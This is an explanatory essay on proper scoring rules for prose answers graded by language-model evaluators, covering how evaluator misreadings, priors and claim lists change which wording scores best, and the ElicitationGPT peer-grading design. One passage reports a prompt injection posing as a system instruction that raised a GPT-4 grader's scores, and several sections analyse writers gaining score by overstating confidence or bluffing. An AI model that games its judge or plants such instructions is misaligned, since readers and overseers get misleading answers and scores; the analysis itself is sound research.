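# Honesty when a model reads and scores the answer: whose beliefs a proper scoring rule rewards

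## Scoring rules and what changes when a model reads the answer

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast after the event. A forecaster states a probability, say 70% for rain tomorrow, and the formula computes a score from that number and the next day's weather. The idea comes from meteorology. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and to John McCarthy, who stated the general condition for such a score in 1956. Economists have since used scoring rules to find out what people believe, and machine-learning researchers use them to train and compare models.

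Researchers now want to score answers in ordinary prose the same way. Prose often contains no number to put into the formula, so a language model has to read the answer and supply one. Whether an honest answer still gets the best score then depends on how the model reads it.

### When honesty scores best

A forecaster's belief is the probability p that it assigns to a claim. Its report r is the probability it states, and the two can differ. Let ω be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, is then

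S(r, ω) = 1 − (r − ω)².

Suppose a forecaster believes a claim at 0.7 and wonders whether to say 0.9, so as to look more certain.

| Report | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false | Expected score at belief 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Overstating gains 0.08 if the claim is true and loses 0.32 if it is false. The forecaster itself thinks the claim will prove false three times in ten, so by its own lights the exaggeration costs 0.04 on average. The same holds for any belief and any report, because the expected score works out as

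1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)².

The forecaster's choice of report affects only the last term, which Dawid and Musio (2014) call the discrepancy in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*. It is the expected score the forecaster loses by reporting r instead of p, and it is zero only when r equals p.

A rule with this property is strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the standard definition. A rule is proper if reporting the belief maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A rule that gives every report half a point is proper, because no report scores higher than the honest one, but it gives no reason to be honest. Replacing the squared distance with the plain distance, 1 − |r − ω|, produces a rule that is not proper at all. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 0.7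 expects a score of 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1, so the rule rewards claiming certainty.

The other common choice is the log score, which gives ln r if the claim is true and ln(1 − r) if it is false. It is strictly proper too. At a belief of 0.7 the honest report has an expected score of about −0.61 and a report of 0.9 about −0.76. The two rules differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who reports 1 for a false claim gets 0 under the quadratic score, but minus infinity under the log score, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. (Many statisticians write both rules as penalties to minimise. Nothing of substance changes, but the signs flip.)

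Calibration describes a forecaster's track record rather than the incentives that properness concerns. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the claims it puts at 70% are true. An honest forecaster with poor judgement will be badly calibrated. In an example from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a model estimated whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. On hard problems its average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The paper also explains that calibration cannot be the whole test of a forecaster, because one that always states the overall average is perfectly calibrated but does not show which answers are right.

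### What the guarantee takes for granted

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) contains a good example of the classical set-up. The prompt contains a description of a patient and a clinical question, and the model must reply with exactly two lines, giving a probability for "No" and a probability for "Yes". In one version, the model is also told that squared error will determine the score. The experimenter fixed the list of possible outcomes before the model replied. The reply is a pair of numbers, so it needs no interpretation, and it has no effect on the patient's condition.

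Proofs of properness rely on all of these assumptions, often without stating them. McCarthy did state the last one, and Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*: neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. They give an example where this assumption fails. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, and cases fall. In the simplest version, no single forecast can come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the choice of scoring rule can partly solve this problem. If the question is yes-or-no and the forecast has only limited influence, some scoring rules bring the best report as close as one likes to a forecast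 that the expert still believes after making it. With more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can do this in general.

A written diagnosis can also have this problem if its score comes from a model that reads it and then decides whether it is correct. The diagnosis does not alter the patient's lungs, but its wording may well alter the model's decision, which enters the formula as ω.

### Why anyone would score prose

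A written answer can do more than give a probability for the question asked. It can raise other possibilities, say how likely each one is, and give reasons. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li et al., 2024) describes a doctor who reads a model's clinical note and then has to choose a treatment. The note itself has to be honest, because it is what the doctor reads. If it asserts the wrong condition with full confidence, the doctor treats the wrong condition. If it puts Condition A at 60% and names B and C as alternatives, the doctor can weigh them.

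Ordinary training does not guarantee this. One standard method scores a model on how well it predicts the next word of example answers. Wu and Hartline (2024) observe in *Elicitation GPT* that this method can score "I don't know" below a wrong answer, because people seldom write "I don't know" in the data. The effect is visible in the experiments of *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), where three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64.0%, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

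Some designs keep a number in the text. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model answers a forecasting question with a short phrase and a probability q. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the phrase matches the true answer and −q² if it does not. If the model believes its phrase is right with probability p, its expected score is 2pq − q², which is highest at q = p, where it equals p². So it does best to name the answer it thinks most likely and state its real confidence in it. *LoVeC* (2025) extends the approach to long answers by having the model attach a numerical confidence to each statement. The reported probability is explicit in both designs, but something must still judge whether the phrase or statement is right. If the answer is prose without numbers, the judge must also infer the probability.

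### The four jobs of the evaluator

Take a man of 58 who has had a fever and a cough for four days. His doctor asks a language model what is wrong, and it replies:

> This is probably bacterial pneumonia. A blood clot in the lung is possible but unlikely. He should start antibiotics today.

The writer is the model that wrote this reply. Suppose it gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7, a clot 0.1, and tuberculosis 0.02, and leaves tuberculosis out of the reply. The evaluator is a second model, which reads the reply and produces the score or the inputs to it. The audience is the doctor. The three can hold different beliefs because each knows different things about the patient and may take the same words to express different probabilities.

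Before any scoring rule can run, the evaluator has to settle four matters that the experimenter settles in the classical set-up.

The scoring system needs a state space, which is a list of claims that can be true or false. The diagnoses of pneumonia and the clot are obvious entries. The advice about antibiotics is harder to classify. The evaluator could count it as a claim about what would help the man, or leave it out because it is an instruction. The reply doesn't mention tuberculosis, but the list may still include it if the evaluator draws the list from a reference answer, the text that the system treats as correct.

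These scoring choices affect what a writer has an incentive to say. The evaluator prompt in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) asks a model to rate its confidence in a statement from 0 to 1, and reserves 1.0 for statements that are not false claims, including "I don't know" and expressions of uncertainty. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as "the earth is round". That is reasonable in a system for catching falsehoods, but a writer rewarded by this rating could get full marks by never asserting anything. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) explains the opposite incentive, which arises when a system adds up points for correct claims. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses no points, the writer should list every condition it can think of. The paper's remedy is to subtract a small constant ε for each claim, so that a claim is worth making only if the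 writer's belief in it exceeds ε.

The scoring rule needs a number, so the evaluator has to read a word like "probably" as a probability. Let T(a) be the probability the evaluator reads from an answer a for a given claim. Suppose the writer believes a claim with probability 0.7 and writes "probably". If the evaluator reads that as 0.7, the score matches the writer's belief. If the evaluator reads it as 0.9, the writer is scored as if it had reported 0.9 and loses the same 0.04 as in the table, even though it didn't exaggerate. It would then score better with a weaker word, however the doctor understands that word. There is no standard value for such words. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives "likely correct" as an example of a phrase that expresses 70%, which is plausible, but a different evaluator could defend 80%. Band and colleagues include this step in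 training, using a model in place of the human reader to turn the text into a forecast.

**Supplying a prior.** The reply doesn't mention tuberculosis, so it gives no probability to score, and the system needs a prior, the probability it assigned to the claim before reading. Wu and Hartline, for instance, use how often the claim holds across a set of reference texts, and score an omission as though the writer had reported that frequency. With a prior of 0.02, our writer loses nothing by the omission. If the reference texts come from a clinic that sees many tuberculosis patients and the prior is 0.3, the writer loses (0.02 − 0.3)², or about 0.08, twice as much as from the misread "probably". A sentence ruling tuberculosis out would have avoided most of that loss, even if the doctor didn't need it.

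**Deciding what is true.** A laboratory culture might determine ω for the man with the cough a week later, but more often the system has only a reference answer or another model's opinion to compare with. *LoVeC* uses a fact-checking model that grades each statement from 0 to 10, so the outcome is a grade rather than simply true or false. The writer then scores best by predicting the evaluator's verdict. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to pneumonia but 0.9 to the evaluator accepting that diagnosis, its expected quadratic score is highest when it reports 0.9.

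### Why a mark out of ten is something else

Many systems skip all of this and ask a model to grade the answer, a practice widespread among leading developers. Agnihotri and Kapoor list DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 among the models whose training relies on a model's judgement of answers, and found no report from their developers on whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

A mark of this kind is not computed from a reported probability and an outcome, so no properness theorem connects it with the writer's belief. A judge that rewards decisive prose might give "This is bacterial pneumonia" a nine and the version with "probably" a seven. The writer would then gain two marks by dropping the hedge, whether its belief was 0.95 or 0.4. A judge that favors caution would reward hedging, also regardless of the writer's belief.

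A model judge can agree closely with human graders and still be manipulated. Wu and Hartline had GPT-4 mark students' reviews of each other's homework by comparing them with the instructor's review. In one algorithms class, the model's ranking of the students had a correlation of 0.84 with the instructor's, where 1 means identical rankings. They then added a paragraph to each review that posed as a system instruction and asked for a slightly higher score. Although the prompt had warned the model about such tricks, marks rose by 0.10 in that class and 0.14 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in peer review, summarisation and question answering. Model judges agreed best with human ratings, but writers could still raise their scores without adding information.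 Lu and colleagues note that the instructor's grades are not proper either, and may encourage students to guess or to pad.

Splitting the evaluation into four jobs makes a guarantee possible. Wu and Hartline prove that their system is proper for writers who either know whether a claim is true or know nothing beyond the prior, provided that the language model reads every text perfectly. They add that the system may not be proper if the model makes reading errors.

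## Whose beliefs the best-scoring answer expresses

In the classical set-up, a forecaster chooses the number that goes into the formula. Here the writer chooses only a text, a, which the evaluator converts into a reading, T(a), and the writer receives the score S(T(a), ω). Wu and Hartline's rule for text follows these steps, mapping the answer to a probability for each claim and then applying an ordinary proper rule to those probabilities. Suppose for now that the writer's wording cannot change the list of claims or whether any of them is true, and that the writer can predict how the evaluator will read each text.

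### The closest reading wins

Under the quadratic score, putting T(a) in place of the report r gives an expected score of

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − T(a))².

Only the last term, the excess loss, depends on the text, so the best-scoring text is the one for which the model's reading is closest to the writer's belief. The expression does not include what the text means to any other reader.

The same argument applies to every proper rule. Let G(p) be the expected score when the reading equals the belief p, and let D(p, q) be how far the expected score falls below G(p) when the reading is q. A text a has an expected score of G(p) − D(p, T(a)). Properness means that D is never negative, and strict properness means that it is also zero only when q = p. Since G(p) doesn't depend on the text, the best text is the one that minimizes D(p, T(a)). *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes D as the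 amount an expert expects to lose by lying about a belief, and a misreading lowers the expected score by the same amount.

Mathematicians call D a Bregman divergence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes it geometrically as the distance at p between the curve of G and the line tangent to it at q, which lies below the curve. For a belief p of 0.7 and a reading q of 0.4, the quadratic score puts the curve at 0.79 and the tangent at 0.70 when both are measured at p. The gap is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 difference between p and q.

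For the log score, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the expected loss added by using the probability q when the right one is p. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains it as the average extra length of a message encoded with the wrong probabilities. It is not symmetric, and it penalises readings near 0 or 1 much more heavily than squared distance does, so the two rules can favour different texts. Suppose the writer of the reply about pneumonia gives a blood clot a probability of 0.10 and can choose between "very unlikely", which the evaluator reads as 0.02, and "possible", which it reads as 0.20. Squared distance favours "very unlikely", with an excess loss of 0.0064 against 0.01 for "possible". The log score favours "possible", with an excess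 loss of 0.037 against 0.084 for "very unlikely".

The log-score result also appears in linguistics. In Rational Speech Act models, which explain why people choose the words they do, a speaker looks for the utterance that brings a listener's beliefs closest to the speaker's own. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in the standard speaker utility that *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) discusses. A writer facing a log score has the same incentives as this speaker, with the evaluator as the listener.

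If the evaluator is inconsistent, the writer also has to consider how much its readings vary. The expected quadratic loss from misreading is the squared distance from the writer's belief p to the average reading, plus the variance of the readings. Suppose a writer believes a claim at 0.8, and the evaluator reads one phrase as 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half. The average reading is 0.8, but the variance adds 0.04 to the expected loss. A phrase that the evaluator always reads as 0.7 adds only 0.01, so the writer does better with that phrase even though it is always misread.

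### What different evaluators reward

The easiest case is an evaluator that reads every text as the audience does. The text that scores best then leaves the audience with the belief closest to the writer's, even if its wording is odd. Band and colleagues use this idea in training by rewarding a model with the logarithm of the probability that a reader of its text gives to the right answer. They define linguistic calibration with respect to a particular reader, so it isn't guaranteed for a different one.

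An evaluator may also be able to register every probability but attach the probabilities to the wrong words. Suppose it reads "likely" as 0.2 and "unlikely" as 0.8. A writer that gives a claim a probability of 0.8 should then call it "unlikely". Doing so loses it no points, and the evaluator's records show a well-calibrated forecaster. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, proves a general version of this for cheap talk, meaning communication in which messages affect payoffs only through the receiver's response. In an equilibrium, neither the sender nor the receiver gains by changing strategy alone. If the sender swaps its messages around and the receiver swaps its interpretations to match, the result is still an equilibrium. The scores therefore never reveal the swap. To detect it, someone has to compare the evaluator's readings with those of a reader outside the system, such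 as the doctor who took "unlikely" in its ordinary sense.

Other evaluators recognise only a few levels of confidence. *Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) studies a sender with infinitely many possible things to convey and only a few words. The sender does best by picking the word whose interpretation is closest to what it has to convey, so each word covers a block of neighbouring cases. In the simplest example, the sender has two words to convey a point between 0 and 1, with every point equally likely. In the most efficient arrangement, one word is interpreted as 1/4 and the other as 3/4, and the sender switches words at 1/2. If an evaluator worked like this, a writer who believed a claim at 0.55 would produce the same text as one who believed it at 0.95. Both would lose 0.04, and neither could reduce that loss by writing something else.

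In that model, the receiver chooses the interpretations that suit the sender's habits. An evaluator's levels may suit the writer much less well. Wu and Hartline's system registers only whether a text agrees with a claim, disagrees with it or does not address it, and in the last case it substitutes the prior. Combine those three readings with the quadratic score, and let the prior for pneumonia be 0.3. The writer who believes in pneumonia at 0.7 loses 0.09 by asserting it outright and 0.16 by leaving it out. It should assert it outright, and so should any writer whose belief exceeds 0.65. The doctor then gets a flat diagnosis from a writer with serious doubts. (Wu and Hartline's theorem does not cover writers with partial beliefs like this one.)

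Finally, an evaluator may give many texts the same reading, which is sometimes desirable. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses systems that convert each adviser's report into an official record before paying for it. It counts a report as faithful if the system converts it into the record that the adviser's information warrants. Two faithful paraphrases earn the same payment, so an adviser gains nothing by adjusting the wording. But texts that share a record may still differ in ways that matter to readers. Suppose an evaluator extracts "80% pneumonia" from a report and ignores a closing line that says the doctor can safely stop looking for other causes. The report scores the same with or without that line. Even a strictly proper rule scores only the reading, so the writer's habits, or whatever else the system rewards, will determine which version gets written.

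### A misreading that rewards "certain"

In an invented example, a writer believes a diagnosis with probability 0.80 and can call it "fairly sure" or "certain". The doctor would take "fairly sure" to mean exactly 0.80 and "certain" to mean 0.99.

| Phrase | What the doctor hears | What the evaluator reads | Excess loss | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fairly sure" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
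| "certain" | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.8375 |

To get the best score, the writer should say "certain". This is still true under the log score, where the excess loss is about 0.009 for "certain" and 0.092 for "fairly sure". If the doctor would order another scan at any probability below 0.95, the patient doesn't get one when the writer says "certain".

This would look like good forecasting in the evaluator's own records. Over many such diagnoses, 80% are right, and the evaluator read each one as 0.85, so the writer appears only slightly overconfident. If the writer had kept to "fairly sure", the records would show forecasts of 0.60 for diagnoses that were right 80% of the time, and the writer would appear seriously underconfident. Checking calibration with the same evaluator therefore repeats the error.

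The writer in this example follows the incentive that a proper rule creates, and the evaluator ends up with almost the same belief as the writer. The writer is not trying to deceive anyone and has no stake in the treatment.

### How much a writer can gain

The quadratic score does limit the reward for departing from honest wording. Call a text honest if the audience would hear it as p, and suppose the evaluator misreads that text by ε, so that its reading is p + ε or p − ε. The honest text has an expected score of G(p) − ε². No text can have an expected score above G(p), because the excess loss is never negative. Switching to another text b therefore gains

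ε² − (p − T(b))²,

which is at most ε². In the example ε is 0.20, so the limit is 0.04, and "certain" gains 0.0375. If the evaluator had misread "fairly sure" by only 0.05, no alternative could have gained more than 0.0025.

The limit is small because the expected score is nearly flat around its maximum, so a modest misreading lowers the score only slightly. Della Penna finds the same quantity for a different kind of error. In that example, a forecaster whose truthful report would be 0.5 can report 0.5 + ε instead, which raises by ε the chance that the system will record the event as having happened. Under the Brier score, the gain is exactly ε².

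Some proper rules penalize misreadings more heavily. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) explains that almost any decision problem generates a proper rule, which scores a forecast by how well the best decision for that forecast turns out. Suppose a system gives a score of ω − 0.65 when the reading is at least 0.65 and zero otherwise. A writer who believes a claim at 0.70 expects to score 0.05 if the evaluator reads that belief correctly, but zero if the evaluator reads 0.60. This misreading of 0.10 lowers the expected score by 0.05, compared with 0.01 under the quadratic score, and the limit under this rule is ε rather than ε².

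Even the quadratic score limits only the gain from departing from honest wording, not how different the higher-scoring text can be. Suppose the evaluator reads "fairly sure" as 0.79, which is 0.01 off, but reads some other text as exactly 0.80. The other text scores higher by 0.0001, even if the doctor would read it as 0.99 or 0.30. If nothing else distinguishes the two texts, a writer who maximizes the score picks the other text. A fixed penalty for departing from honest wording would outweigh such a small gain, but the score has none. Raising the stakes doesn't help, because it multiplies the gain and everything else in the score by the same factor.

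Limiting how far the audience can be misled requires a stronger assumption. Suppose the evaluator's reading lies within ε of the audience's for every text the writer could submit, and at least one of those texts is honest. The evaluator then reads the honest text within ε of p, so it must read the winning text within ε of p too. The audience's reading of the winning text is within ε of the evaluator's, and so within 2ε of p. With an ε of 0.05, the doctor could be off by at most 0.10. The weak point is that the assumption must hold for every text. The evaluator might read ordinary answers well in tests, but a writer looking for the highest score can benefit from a single unusual text that it reads badly.

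The log score has no such limit. Suppose the writer gives a clot a probability of 0.10 and writes "I can't exclude a clot", but the evaluator takes this as a polite dismissal and reads it as 0. The term p ln(p/q) is then infinite. Because the writer expects a one-in-ten chance of an infinitely bad score, any text read as a probability strictly between 0 and 1 has a better expected score, even one that calls the clot almost certain. A reading of 0.001 would make the loss finite, but it would still lower the expected score by 0.37, compared with 0.0098 under the quadratic score.

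Small errors also increase the loss more near the extremes. For a small misreading ε, the log score's excess loss is roughly ε²/(2p(1 − p)), which is 2ε² for a belief of 0.5 but about 25ε² for a belief of 0.02. Della Penna's robustness results therefore require a bounded score, which rules out the plain log score but allows a clipped one. If the system treats every reading below 0.01 as 0.01, the excess loss from dismissing the clot is finite, at about 0.14, but still fourteen times the 0.01 that a reading of 0 would lose under the quadratic score.

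### Three meanings of honesty

The writer who says "certain" is honest in one sense and dishonest in others. Let M(a) be the probability that the text a expresses in its ordinary meaning, and A(a) the probability that the audience takes from it. Honesty could mean that the writer says what it believes, so M(a) = p; that it causes the evaluator to read that belief, so T(a) = p; or that it causes the audience to hold that belief, so A(a) = p. A proper rule rewards T(a) = p, or the closest match the available texts allow. None of these senses requires 0.80 to have been a sensible belief.

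Philosophers have not settled which of these matters most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, lying has no universally accepted definition, and one open question is whether lying is always a form of deceiving.

The case for M(a) = p is that it requires only what the writer can control. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, given what it observes. The paper contrasts this with truthfulness, which requires the answer to be correct. An agent with limited knowledge can always be honest in this sense, even when it cannot be truthful. The definition concerns a single best guess, so it would allow the same unqualified answer whether the agent's probability was 0.51 or 0.99. Requiring the answer to express that probability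 is a stricter version of the same idea.

Sobel similarly defines lying as sending a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. This definition doesn't depend on how the audience will react, so a writer can avoid lying without knowing who will read the answer. It also fits ordinary usage fairly well. Sobel describes an experiment by Coleman and Kay with eight stories, one for each combination of whether the statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. People most often classed as lies the four stories in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

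One objection is that M(a) does not exist. The words "fairly sure" mean 0.80 only because people use and hear them that way. If meaning always depends on some reader, then "saying what you believe" amounts to causing some reader to adopt that belief, and we must again ask which reader. The definitions above assume that this problem doesn't arise. Friedl and colleagues assume that questions refer unambiguously to something in a language the developers and the agent share. Sobel assumes a common understanding of what messages mean, with exactly one way to say each thing, and notes that natural language isn't like that.

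A standard can depend on readers in general without depending on any one of them. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 0.8 has misunderstood the word, because nearly every other English speaker would disagree. The same goes for an evaluator that reads "certain" as 0.85. One could estimate M(a) by asking many competent readers what a phrase conveys.

This reply seems right, but it gives only a range. If competent readers place "fairly sure" anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, a writer who believes 0.75 and one who believes 0.85 can both use it honestly. The standard rules out "certain" at a belief of 0.80, but it doesn't settle whether an evaluator that reads "fairly sure" as 0.76 is mistaken.

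Making T(a) = p the target avoids this vagueness, because a fixed evaluator gives each text a definite reading that anyone with access can check. Della Penna's definition of a faithful report works this way, since it depends on the record that the system extracts. The case for this target is strongest when the decision-maker uses the record and never sees the prose. If the doctor's screen shows only "85%", then "certain" is just a code for that number, and the doctor ends up 0.05 away from the writer's belief, compared with 0.20 if the writer had chosen "fairly sure". But if the doctor reads the prose, the code doesn't help unless the doctor knows it too.

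That leaves A(a) = p. The best argument for it is that people ask for answers to learn something, and a writer can defeat this purpose while saying only what it believes. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, use an old story about St Athanasius, who was rowing along a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away", and rowed on. He believed what he said and had excellent evidence for it, but he gave his pursuers less information than they needed, and they drew the wrong conclusion. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward object on these grounds to the common practice in AI research of equating honesty with saying only what one believes and has evidence for.

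In another of their examples, a man asks a woman whether it will rain, and she wants to answer honestly. She believes, with good reason, that it won't, but he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. A flat "it won't rain" would invite him to rely on her more than her evidence justifies, so she should hedge. If he were only deciding whether to take an umbrella, the flat answer would be fine, even though her belief and evidence would be the same.

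If the audience's belief were the whole test of honesty, a writer would have to exaggerate to get the right probability across to a patient who discounts everything a computer says. A listener could also make any speaker dishonest by refusing to believe a careful and true report. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues avoid that result by asking whether a fully informed bystander would judge that the act gives the listener good reason to trust the speaker, not whether the listener actually does.

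An answer can also have more than one audience. In the paper's example, three friends go climbing, and Bella is always fifteen minutes late. Moritz wants to start at 16:30, so he announces 16:15. Kin has discussed the problem with him and understands that he means 16:30, but Bella doesn't. Under the same norms of conversation, the same sentence is honest towards Kin and dishonest towards Bella. An evaluator can, like Kin, decode the writer's words correctly while the doctor takes them literally.

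For a system meant to inform people who read the prose, the most important target is A(a) = p, and M(a) = p constrains how the writer reaches it. Without that constraint, a writer could exploit its readers' misunderstandings to steer them towards the right number. The writer who says "certain" when its belief is 0.80 meets neither condition, because it says something it doesn't believe and leaves the doctor further from its belief than "fairly sure" would have.

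### When the three coincide

Every best-scoring text is honest in all three senses if two conditions hold. First, the writer has a text available that states its belief p and that both the evaluator and the audience read correctly, so M(a) = T(a) = A(a) = p. This text has no excess loss, so no other text can score better. Second, any other text that the evaluator reads as p must also mean p and be read as p by the audience. Under a strictly proper rule, only texts that the evaluator reads as exactly p can then tie for the best score, and the second condition ensures that they are all honest.

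A system that meets the first condition but not the second rewards honesty, but it rewards some misleading answers equally. Wu and Hartline's theorem for a perfect evaluator establishes only part of the first condition, M(a) = T(a) = p, for the writers it covers, and it does not cover what the audience understands from the same words.

Both conditions are harder to meet with several audiences. Suppose the writer's probability is 0.80, and a doctor reads "fairly sure" in a note as 0.80 while the patient reads it as 0.95. If the evaluator interprets the phrase as the doctor does, it will reward wording that misleads the patient. An evaluator that reads like the patient will reward a weaker phrase, which the doctor may take as real doubt. The writer can be honest with both only by finding wording that both read as 0.80. Writing "80%" might work, if the evaluator also reads it as 0.80.

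## Choosing which claims are scored and how silence counts

An evaluator needs a list of claims to look for before it can infer a probability from an answer. Both the writer of the answer and the people who wrote the reference answers could influence that list. The most fully worked-out design is ElicitationGPT, which Wu and Hartline built for peer grading, where students review one another's homework. It scores a student's review using the instructor's review of the same homework as the reference answer.

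### From reference texts to a score

ElicitationGPT needs several reference texts on similar cases, such as an instructor's reviews of eight submissions to one assignment. It then works in five steps.

1. A language model summarises the reference texts into a list of claims, such as "the base case is correct".
2. For each claim, the model marks whether each reference text agrees, disagrees or does not mention it.
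3. The system counts how often the references agree with the claim. That frequency is the prior.
4. The model marks the student's review against the same list.
5. A proper scoring rule compares the student's marks with the marks of the instructor's review of that submission. "Agree" counts as a probability of 1, "disagree" as 0, and "not mentioned" as the prior. In the simplest version, the system averages the scores over all the claims.

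In the fifth step, Wu and Hartline assume that on each claim a student either knows the truth or knows nothing beyond the prior. They call such beliefs know-it-or-not. The assumption fits their setting fairly well, because a student who has found the faulty line in a proof is sure of it, and one who hasn't read the proof can only go by how often such proofs fail. Lu and colleagues, who use two of the same classes, also observe that reviewers either take a side on a claim or give no information about it. The assumption fits medical diagnosis less well, because a doctor can study a case thoroughly and still be only 70% confident.

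Instructors' reference reviews rarely list everything a student got right, so Wu and Hartline count an instructor's silence on a claim as agreement. This is usually sensible, but it depends on how the model has divided up the claims. In their worked example, seven of eight instructor reviews say that the answers are correct. The eighth says that the student "proved" a false result, but the model files that remark under a separate claim about incorrect answers. The eighth review is therefore silent on the first claim and is counted as agreeing that the answers were correct.

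### The V-shaped score

The scoring rule comes from Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*. Let π be the prior for a claim, and suppose it is no higher than 1/2. As before, ω is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, although "true" here means that the instructor's review agrees with it. In the form that Lu and colleagues use, the scores are

"yes": 1/2 + (ω − π) / (2(1 − π))

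"no": 1/2 − (ω − π) / (2(1 − π))

silence: 1/2.

For a prior above 1/2, "yes" and "no" swap roles. Suppose the claim is that a proof's induction step has a gap, which is true of 20% of submissions.

| Report | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false | Expected score at belief 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 1 | 0.375 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5 |
| "no" | 0 | 0.625 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 |
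| silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The formal definition in Wu and Hartline's paper has the two wrong-answer scores the other way round. A "no" would then be worth 0.575 at a belief of 0.2, so a student who knew nothing should give it instead of staying silent. The values in the table agree with the paper's verbal description, in which a wrong report scores lowest when the truth is the less likely outcome.)

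The best expected score at belief p is 1/2 + |p − π| / (2(1 − π)), which is V-shaped in p and lowest at the prior π. A student who finds a gap gains 0.5 over silence, while one who confirms that there is no gap gains only 0.125, because most submissions have none.

To reward effort, Li and colleagues looked for the proper rule, with scores between 0 and 1, that most increases a forecaster's expected score when it studies the case instead of reporting the prior. If reading the proof settles the question, the V-shaped score rises from 0.5 to an expected 0.7, a gain of 0.2, and the quadratic score rises from 0.84 to 1, a gain of 0.16. The difference is larger if reading leaves some doubt and only moves the student's belief to 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. The V-shaped score then gains 0.0625 and the quadratic score gains 0.01.

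The rule strengthens the incentive to read but weakens the incentive to admit ignorance. At the prior, all three reports tie, so a student who hasn't opened the homework loses nothing by guessing. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) notes the same indifference between the rule's two options. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, which Li and colleagues say can be fixed by mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule. If the quadratic score made up a tenth of the total, silence would have an expected score 0.004 higher than "no" at a belief of 0.2.

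The know-it-or-not assumption rules out partial beliefs, and the mixture does not help much with them. A student who thinks there is a 25% chance of a gap expects 0.531 from a flat "yes" and 0.5 from silence. Under the quadratic score, the same student should stay silent, because a "yes" beats silence only if the belief exceeds 0.6. For the man with the cough, a writer who puts tuberculosis at 0.03 when the prior is 0.02 gets the best V-shaped score by writing "he has tuberculosis". Someone who knows the rule could read this as "slightly more likely than usual", but the doctor would take it literally.

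### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the system assumes a prior of 0.5 for the gap, but the true rate is still 0.2. The V-shaped score now gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for silence. A student who hasn't looked at the submission, but knows that most have no gap, expects 0.8 from answering "no" and only 0.5 from honest silence. The bluff is right four times out of five, so the student's record also looks respectable. But it is wrong on every submission that has a gap, which is where the author of the homework most needed to hear about it.

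The wrong prior can also remove the incentive to read. If reading would only move the student's belief to 0.1 or 0.3, "no" is the best report in both cases, and the student expects to score 0.8 with or without reading.

Much smaller errors also matter. If the system assumes 0.25 instead of 0.2, "no" scores 0.533, still more than silence. The advantage is proportional to the gap between the assumed and true rates, so any error creates one. The quadratic score tolerates larger errors. With a true rate of 0.2, silence beats "no" as long as the assumed prior is below 0.4, and even at 0.5 the bluff gains only 0.05. Li and colleagues also prove that, among rules that don't use the prior, the quadratic score's worst-case reward for effort is within a constant factor of the best possible. But that result applies to forecasters who state a number. If an answer can leave a claim out, the system needs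 a prior to score the omission, whichever rule it uses.

ElicitationGPT avoids some of this problem because it counts the prior from the same references it uses for scoring. If two of the eight instructor reviews report a gap, the prior is exactly right for a student who can't tell which of the eight submissions is under review. If a system applies the count to new cases, the prior may be wrong. With a true rate of 0.2, eight old cases have about a 17% chance of containing no examples and about a 6% chance of containing four or more.

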